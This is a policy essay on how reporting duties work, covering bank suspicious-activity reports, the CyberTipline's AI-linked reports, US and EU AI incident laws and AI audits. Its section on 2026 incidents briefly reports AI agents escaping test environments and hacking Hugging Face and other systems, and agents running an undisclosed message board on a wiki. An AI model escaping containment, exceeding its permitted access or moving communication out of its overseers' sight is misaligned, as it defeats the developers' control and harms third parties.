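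Weak reports do the most damage when investigators are short of time. Suppose banks file 100 reports, 40 of them right, and an investigator who can't rank them has time to check 50. The investigator will find about 20 cases. If a higher fine produces 1,000 reports, 60 of them right, banks have identified 20 more cases, but the investigator will find about three. With a perfect ranking, the investigator would find 40 cases among the 100 reports and 50 among the 1,000. Extra reports can help or hurt, depending on how well someone can rank them.

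Takáts proposes lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks would lose little overall but still have a reason not to file weak reports.

American figures up to 2004 fit the model. Fines and restitution rose six-fold between 1996 and 2001 and the number of reports climbed steeply, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, complained that banks were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

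### What investigators do with 4.8 million bank reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Penalties have grown much faster. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in 2025 for all violations of the banking rules, compared with $35 million in 2004 for failures to report alone.

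FinCEN doesn't publish what share of reports gets used. It does give figures for five FBI programmes, which cover crimes such as fraud, terrorism and corruption. About 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4% of all reports filed, named people under investigation in those programmes. The share that proves useful must be higher, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may matter years later.

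Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had a suspicious-activity report on the main suspect in about 71% of the cases they opened in 2025, but only about 10% of the cases began with one. They evidently use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect.

This weakens the crying-wolf argument for banks. Takáts describes an investigator who reads reports to choose a target, so weak reports get in the way. But an investigator who searches a database for a suspect's name never sees the millions of reports about other people. Over-reporting still hampers the search for new suspects, which is part of the job of the review teams that the IRS leads or joins in 94 federal court districts. It also leaves innocent customers in a police database. Takáts mentions that banks wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

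In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 database users, 86% said the data had helped open a new investigation or examination. This is weaker evidence because many users didn't respond, as FinCEN acknowledges, and a satisfied user may have needed only a few good reports out of millions.

### Two Italian studies

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly whether pressure to report lowers quality. It covered 736 Italian banks, 325 of which inspectors visited in 2012 and 2013. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports than they otherwise would have, mainly when the inspectors followed up with disciplinary action. The increase included reports that the Italian authority rated as high-risk, so Gara and colleagues concluded that banks were not crying wolf.

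A rise in good reports doesn't settle the matter, however, because their share of all reports matters too. In the example of 100 and 1,000 reports, the number of true ones also rose, from 40 to 60, but the investigator found far fewer of them. In the raw averages for inspected banks, the share of good reports fell from 55% before the visit to 47% after it. This is a mild dilution, and it may have causes other than the visit, since the raw averages don't allow for differences between banks or changes over time.

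*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion, using data from 2009 to 2012. Italy had just told banks to judge risk for themselves instead of following fixed criteria, hoping for fewer and better reports. The researchers found that banks probably reported more innocent customers and missed fewer launderers. They inferred part of this result from a model, because nobody can count the launderers whom banks missed.

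How supervisors enforce the duty may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies cite earlier work by Unger and van Waarden, who compared the same kind of reform in the Netherlands and the United States. Reports improved in the Netherlands, where supervisors concentrated on teaching banks what to look for. US supervisors relied on harsh penalties, and banks there mostly filed more reports.

### The CyberTipline before the AI surge

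The CyberTipline receives reports of child sexual exploitation from the public and online companies. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs it and passes the reports to police. US companies must report any suspected child sexual abuse material they become aware of. They can be fined for knowingly failing to do so, but not for sending a report that proves useless. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, more than 99% of them from companies.

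In 2024, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed people at platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement about how they handled these reports. Police were overwhelmed, but the researchers thought poor triage was a bigger problem than volume. Two reports could look equally serious even though only one would lead officers to a child in danger. Many platforms sent too little information, and NCMEC had been slow to improve its technology. If nobody at the platform had viewed a file, police might need a warrant to open it.

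Some of this work has since become easier. NCMEC's staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, and software now recognises those files when another company reports them. This saves staff a lot of reviewing, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent that year were unique. NCMEC also identified more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. But police could not use a very large number of the reports made in 2025.

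### What 1.5 million AI-linked reports contained

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure as follows, in rounded numbers that add up to about 1.43 million.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
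| An unclear use of AI | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | 3,000 |

Only about one report in 200 was of a user generating or possessing AI-made material. Nearly three-quarters of the reports came from Amazon, and NCMEC found nothing in Amazon's reports that police could act on.

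Outsiders misread the surge for months. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. The following January, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Bloomberg discovered that Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports and that, by Amazon's own account, none concerned AI-generated material. The reports came from software that compared Amazon's AI training data with a list of known abuse images.

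Many of the matches were also wrong. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had made its scan over-inclusive to avoid missing anything, and that this produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn at the end of January that it had learned of the false matches only the week before. The reports had included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, so NCMEC could not check the matches.

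Amazon's conduct fits the crying-wolf model well. Reporting took little effort because software did the filing, failing to report was risky, and the form gave little indication of how good each match was. Companies ticked the same "Generative AI" box for newly made images, old images in training data and written requests.

Other published totals are fairly easy to reconcile with the table. NCMEC's annual report counts 182,000 cases of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI material, which is the sum of the table's 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cites a figure from Childlight, a child safety institute, that is roughly the 1.5 million minus Amazon's reports. The article also states that AI's role was unclear in more than 200,000 reports, compared with 133,000 in the table. The 70,000 or so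 that NCMEC's categories leave unexplained may account for this gap, which is about the same size.

Even so, AI-made abuse material is not rare. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, but companies had marked only about 11,000 of them as such. Companies also put the AI label on many reports that contained no AI-made images. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that analysts at Britain's Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

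### Better forms instead of fewer reports

It is less clear that Amazon's reports overwhelmed anyone. An investigator who picked AI-linked reports at random would have spent almost three-quarters of the time on Amazon's. But each report carries its sender's name, so police could set all of Amazon's aside together, though they would then miss any real case among them.

Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the single box with options that show AI's role in each report. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children and mixtures of the two. Better forms would undermine Takáts's assumption that all reports look alike. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example include the file and the user's location, and 40 of those 100 are right. An investigator with time for 50 reports would start with that group and find about 20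 true cases, as many as when banks filed only 100 reports. The other 900 reports, with 20 true cases among them, would stay on file in case a name came up again.

A better form is useful only if companies fill it in. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting system, but that companies decide almost entirely what to include in their reports. In 2025 more than 10% of industry reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies where more than half the reports had this problem. By early 2026 it had seen significant improvements from three of them, Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, and could refer more of their reports to police. It gave no figures, but these companies evidently had more useful information than they had been reporting.

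Compulsory fields would extend this to companies that don't respond to embarrassment. They suit facts that a company already has, such as a user's account details, the file itself or the closeness of a match. They are less reliable for opinions. Italian banks must rate the risk of each report from 1 to 5, and on average they rated 12.9 reports a quarter as high risk, while the authority rated 10.0 as high risk. A company that fears a fine can exaggerate its suspicion as easily as it can send too many reports. Small firms may also struggle to supply details that a large platform collects automatically, so a law would need to let them send an incomplete report when a child may be in danger.

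### Cases that nobody would volunteer

The best evidence for reporting duties comes from child sex trafficking. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required companies to report trafficking and online enticement in addition to abuse images, which they already reported. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC had warned for years that traffickers were openly using the internet, and it believes the new total is closer to the real extent of the crime.

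Victims could not have filled this gap themselves. Only about 5,700 of the 21.3 million reports in 2025 came directly from a victim, though that was more than twice the previous year's number. Children may be ashamed, afraid of the offender or unaware that anyone has copied their pictures. Platforms can see evidence that a child can't, but a platform that reports voluntarily draws attention to crimes on its own service. A legal duty removes some of that disadvantage because competitors have to report too. Supporters of AI incident laws make a similar argument.

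Yet the twelve-fold rise in reports also fits the crying-wolf model, which predicts more reports when failing to report becomes punishable. NCMEC doesn't state how many of the 105,877 reports led police to a child, or how many described the same child. If a tenth of the reports in both years were accurate, the duty to report exposed thousands of additional cases. If nearly all the early reports were accurate and few of the later ones were, police may have gained little and lost time. The rise in reports alone doesn't show which is true.

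### Following reports to their outcomes

To find out, NCMEC and FinCEN would need to record what happened to each report and publish, for every platform or bank, how many reports it sent, how many an investigator opened, and how many identified a victim, started a case or added evidence to one. If a new duty or a higher fine leads a company to send ten times as many reports, the duty has helped if investigators find more real cases, but if they find fewer, the extra reports have probably hindered them.

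Collecting those outcomes is difficult. About 77% of CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned uploads from outside the United States, so NCMEC would depend on replies from police in many countries. Bank reports may take years to matter, and FinCEN would have to count the searches that turned up a useful report as well as the investigations that began with one.

A low success rate could also reflect a shortage of investigators, since unopened reports produce no results. To account for this, police could fully investigate a random sample of each large sender's reports. If they checked 300 reports from one company and found no real case, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its reports were true. That company should have to improve its detector or supply more evidence. A company with many true reports should keep sending them, even if police can't yet open them all.

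NCMEC could test its new form in the same way, by introducing it to randomly chosen companies first. The duty to report would stay the same for everyone, and NCMEC could compare how many real cases police found per hour of work with each form. If the new form raised that number, poor information had been a large part of the problem. If it made no difference, the case for reporting fees or lower fines would be stronger.

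## What AI incident laws do with the reports they collect

AI incident laws are recent enough to require officials to record what happens to each report from the first day of reporting, but so far they mostly regulate the companies that send reports. In California and New York, a developer has days or hours to report an incident, while the state office that receives the report has no deadline for reading it.

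### Deadlines for companies and for officials

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public, but the law doesn't define a review or set a deadline for one. After a review, Cal OES may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

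The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of an incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, starting in January 2027. The 72 hours start when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Reports go to a new office called DIGIT, inside the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT must review developers' reports too, again with no deadline.

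The EU has two sets of rules. The first, Article 73 of its AI Act, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Unlike the American laws, Article 73 also sets a deadline for the authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and must notify the European Commission immediately.

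Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 for most systems, and Article 73 would cover almost nothing during such a delay.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under a separate part of the Act. Companies that provide the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that sign the code also agree to send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond.

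| Rules | Company's deadline | Who receives the report | Recipient's duty | Recipient's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Cal OES | Review it | None |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | DIGIT | Review it | None |
| Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | None in the code | None |

SB 53 does impose duties on one other kind of recipient, large AI companies. They must let employees who assess these risks report dangers to them anonymously. The company must then update the employee each month on its investigation and what it has done, and share such disclosures with its directors every quarter. A person who reports the same danger to Cal OES has no right to updates.

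The laws also penalize only companies. A large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined up to $1 million in either state for failing to report, and up to $3 million in New York for a repeat violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but neither law sets a fine for those that don't.

### Who reads the reports

In California, developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal but doesn't state how many reports have arrived or how many people read them. Cal OES's first annual summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of such summaries, shows none filed early.

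Even the annual summary may not show a backlog, because the law requires it to cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If the office received 40 reports and reviewed ten, it could leave out the other 30. New York's law has the same wording, and its first summary is not due until January 2028. So an incident that a company reports within three days in early 2027 may not appear in any official count for almost a year.

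New York is still staffing DIGIT, its AI oversight office. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September. Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at an AI security company, will be deputy director and oversee the law's introduction. In November the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). In addition to incident reports, DIGIT has to read summaries that large developers must send it, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of AI.

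These offices may receive little information about each incident. Both states' laws require the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. They don't require the form to cover logs, the number of people affected or what the company has done since. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to. Police had a similar problem when platforms left details out of child-abuse reports, which made the reports look alike.

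California could also stop receiving some reports. If Cal OES accepts a federal reporting rule as equivalent, a developer can follow that rule instead, without sending California anything. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of the federal report when they file it.

### What could happen after a report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It groups what the recipient of a report can do into sharing the information with others, publishing it, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. California and New York allow officials to share incident reports and require an anonymised summary, but neither state requires an audit or regulatory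 action after an incident.

Sharing reports could still be useful, because the same model usually runs in every state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law allows DIGIT to share reports with other government bodies, and the shared reports remain exempt from public-records requests.

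Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible. Few systems manage both, and aviation separates the two functions by having NASA collect the reports. The state AI laws combine them. DIGIT must consider forwarding each incident report to the attorney general, who can sue a company for breaking its own published safety framework. A company may therefore have to hand over evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to decide that a borderline event was not an incident.

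A company's failure to report an incident matters less when other people can report it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add information to another 7%. Members of the public can report AI incidents in both states, but their reports may have little effect if officials don't have to read them.

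### The 2026 incidents

Three disputes in 2026 show how little the American laws required after a suspected failure. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required extra safeguards only for a model that posed a high hacking risk and could also work independently for long periods. The company believed the model couldn't do the latter, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Only California's attorney general can take such a claim to court, and SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding whether to, so no one else can force a ruling on whether a company has misread its own framework.

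Later in the year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that SB 53 did not require the hack to be reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company wanted the law made stricter.

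The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. The definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less damage than that can qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

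In September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks but not disclosed it. OpenAI had signed the EU code, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category. The company promised to publish standards for disclosing such behaviour during training, testing and use. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that no existing American transparency law would have covered these events, and that a change in the law would last longer than a voluntary promise.

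The EU may be the first to test what an official investigation adds. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, the disclosures will have led to questions from the Commission but no ruling. If the Commission fines a company mainly because of what it chose to disclose, others may disclose less.

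### The precedent in Ireland

The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives companies a short deadline to report data breaches but sets no deadline for authorities to decide complaints. Since May 2018, companies have had 72 hours to report a breach, the same limit that New York chose for AI incidents. When an individual complains, the national authority must update the complainant on the case within three months, or the complainant can go to court.

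Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads the most important cases. The campaign group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect. The Irish authority announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later, and fined the sites' owner, Meta, €390 million. More staff might have shortened the wait, but some of it was spent settling a dispute with other countries' authorities, which had rejected part of Ireland's draft decisions.

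This kind of delay led Cebrian and colleagues to expect similar trouble in AI supervision. In November 2025, the EU responded to the delay by adopting a regulation that sets deadlines for the authorities as well. From April 2027, they will have 15 months to investigate most cross-border complaints and up to 12 more for complex ones. That is still a long time for the complainant, but outsiders will be able to tell when a case is late without arguing about how long an investigation should take.

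### Too many reports or too few?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act will probably bring in too few reports from companies. Only a handful of companies train models above the computing threshold, and the events they must report are so extreme that a year could pass without one. The laws also give them little reason to send doubtful reports. In the crying-wolf model, heavy fines for not reporting lead to many weak reports, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

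Some of the definitions also depend on facts a developer can't see. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may know a thief has copied its model but not what the thief does with it. The theft becomes reportable in California only after someone is hurt, perhaps in another country and without any visible link to the model. By then, a warning may be too late. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

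Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria of their own for deciding which incidents need an international response and tested them on ten real cases. The criteria include immediate triggers for events such as the theft of model weights, a check for incidents with a common cause, and a provision for near misses. Five cases, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign, qualified for a full international response, and two qualified for a lower-level alert. The other three qualified for neither. One of these was a failure to pass on a credible sign of danger, and OpenAI's critics see the same kind of failure in the Tumbler Ridge case.

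The researchers tested their own criteria on cases they had selected, so the results can't show what share of incidents the laws would miss. Some results also depended on generous scoring. Two cases, one about fake sexual images and one about psychological harm from chatbots, didn't reach the required level in any single category on the written scale, and counted as severe only when the researchers considered many small harms together. The cases still show why a law that judges each event separately can overlook a large problem.

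At the peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 of the fake images an hour. Requiring a report for each image would generate about 160,000 reports a day at that rate. If each image had to be serious enough on its own to require a report, there might be none. EU rules for banks and other financial firms solve this by requiring a firm to combine computer failures that share a cause and report them as one incident. Under a similar AI law, the regulator would have received one report about Grok that included the number of images.

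Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If each user counted as an incident, no regulator could read all the reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate and requiring a report when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose the agreed limit is 0.08%. A rise to 0.09% after a model update would produce one report, and the regulator could ask what the update had changed.

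This method would count the first half-million people as normal, so a regulator would need to lower the limit over time or order improvements even when the rate is steady. Companies would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, whereas Anthropic has measured how often conversations might undermine a user's control over their own life, so nobody can yet compare their rates.

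Article 73 could have the opposite problem and bring in too many reports. The serious incidents it covers include breaches of any EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues note that a provider would first have to list all such obligations and work out how a breach of each would appear in its data. A cautious provider might report every complaint of discrimination while another might report none, so the number of reports would depend more on how providers' lawyers interpret the law than on how the software behaves.

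The state offices could also receive more reports than they can review, though from the public. Anyone can use California's portal, and language models make false reports easy to write. Cal OES can avoid this problem by not reading the public's reports, but it would then miss the events that companies decided not to report.

### Duties for the recipient

California may soon revise its rules. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. The changes below would suit either state, and most would take little effort while reports are few.

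The office that receives the reports should have deadlines. It could acknowledge each company's report within two days, sort it by urgency within seven and give a reasoned decision within 60. Seven days is realistic, since NASA's analysts screen aviation reports within five working days and Article 73 already gives national authorities a week to act. The 60-day deadline needs more flexibility, because officials under pressure may close a hard case just to meet it. They could take longer if they told the company why and when to expect an answer. If they missed that date too, the case could go automatically to the attorney general or a legislative committee.

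Each office should also publish how many reports it received, opened and closed, how many led to a remedy, and the age of the oldest open case. Totals are much less likely than descriptions to reveal which company had an incident. Companies may object to even anonymous descriptions for this reason, because there are so few developers. The office could publish totals every three months and keep the details for the annual summary. It should count reports from companies and the public separately, so that many unread public complaints don't make its handling of company reports look worse than it is.

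To keep those deadlines, the office needs staff in proportion to its workload. Suppose a report takes 40 hours to investigate and an investigator works 1,600 hours a year. At 80% load, which leaves time for sudden bursts of reports, each investigator can handle 32 reports a year. An office that receives 400 would need 12 or 13 investigators. New York can pay for them because the RAISE Act charges DIGIT's running costs to large developers in proportional shares. Those shares should depend on a company's size, not on how many reports it files, since a charge per report would let companies save money by not reporting.

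Companies should be able to report an event early, before they know whether it meets the legal definition. In return, the law could require updates every few weeks, as the EU code does, and a final account of the cause and the fix. An early report shouldn't count as an admission of fault. Near misses could go to a separate body with no power to punish, as in aviation. The Hugging Face hack would have suited an early report, whether or not it met the legal definition.

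Reports from the public need a different method, because most of them may be mistaken or invented. Software could group those that describe the same model and the same event, and an official could read each group. The official should also read a random sample of the rest. If the sample contained several real incidents, the office would have to read more.

Random checks could also find incidents that companies failed to report. An inspector might pick 50 entries a year from a developer's internal log of failures and ask why each was not reported. The developer could leave embarrassing events out of the log, so the inspector would also need to compare it with complaints from employees and customers.

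## What happens to the findings of AI audits

An incident report starts with something going wrong, but an audit takes place on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The auditor chooses what to test, gathers evidence and reaches findings, for example that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. By then the auditor has detected, sorted and judged the problem, and the only step left is to remedy it.

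The audited company usually picks and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest similar to that of a university investigating its own staff. Even an honest auditor's findings achieve little if the company can ignore them. Laws in New York City, the European Union and Illinois differ mainly in what they require after an audit.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or sorts applicants for jobs and promotions. An employer that relies on such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators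 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a result of 0.3 and keep using the software unless another law prohibits it.

Few employers posted an audit or a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so other industries may differ. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in a search that ran until November 2024, but these covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

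The missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law, which applies only when the software's output decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other evidence. Two employers can use the same program, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Outsiders can't check that decision, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

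The posted audits probably give too favourable a picture. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

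Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 are women, the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. They also saw employers and auditors replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. The city kept no public archive, so an applicant could not look up whether a poor result had improved.

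### What the Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints in two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that helps to explain why there were so few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

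The department did little better when it looked for violations itself. It checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department didn't use its formal workbook for such checks or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. That may explain why it checked only 32 companies, but it doesn't explain why it missed so many possible violations among them.

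Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and review audits more carefully. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 possible violations that the Comptroller had found, so some of them may never get a decision.

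### Platform audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor rates compliance with each legal obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend fixes, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains.

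The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem (the rule is reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). X (2025), for example, answered an audit dated 1 September with an implementation report the same month. According to EU Reporter, companies must send their audits to the European Commission and a national authority, and publish them within three months of completing the implementation report.

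KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in the audit system looking worthwhile.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
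| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts the first-year audit opinions on 18 of the 19 services as negative because it includes milder, "qualified" opinions. Overall opinions look much worse than opinions on single obligations because one failure is usually enough to make the whole audit negative. If an audit covers 80 obligations, a failure rate of 6% means about five failures.

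The share of negative opinions on single obligations nearly halved, which suggests that platforms fixed some of what auditors found. Negative opinions on recommender systems, which choose what users see, disappeared. But four services were new to the audits in 2025, and results for individual services changed a lot. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service.

A platform must promptly tell people who flag illegal content what it has decided and how to contest the decision. In 2025, 43% of audits gave a negative opinion on this duty, more than on any other, and KPMG found "limited evidence of durable remediation". Negative opinions on how a platform handles users' complaints about its decisions also became more common.

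A company's audit opinion may also improve because it changed auditors. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that in the first year, X was the only company to receive negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as disinformation. X then changed auditors. The next year it received no negative opinions on individual obligations, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the Commission's investigations. X may have fixed the problems, or the new auditor may have been more lenient.

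The Commission has no deadline for acting on an audit. Its rules describe audits as one of several sources that can inform supervision. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 requests for information, opened 15 investigations and concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. It is unclear how many of these began with an auditor's finding. An investigation can also leave the public with less information from an audit. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was already investigating both platforms. Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025.

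### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It resembles California's and New York's laws, with similar duties to report incidents and the same definition of large developers, but from 2028 it also requires those developers to have a yearly audit.

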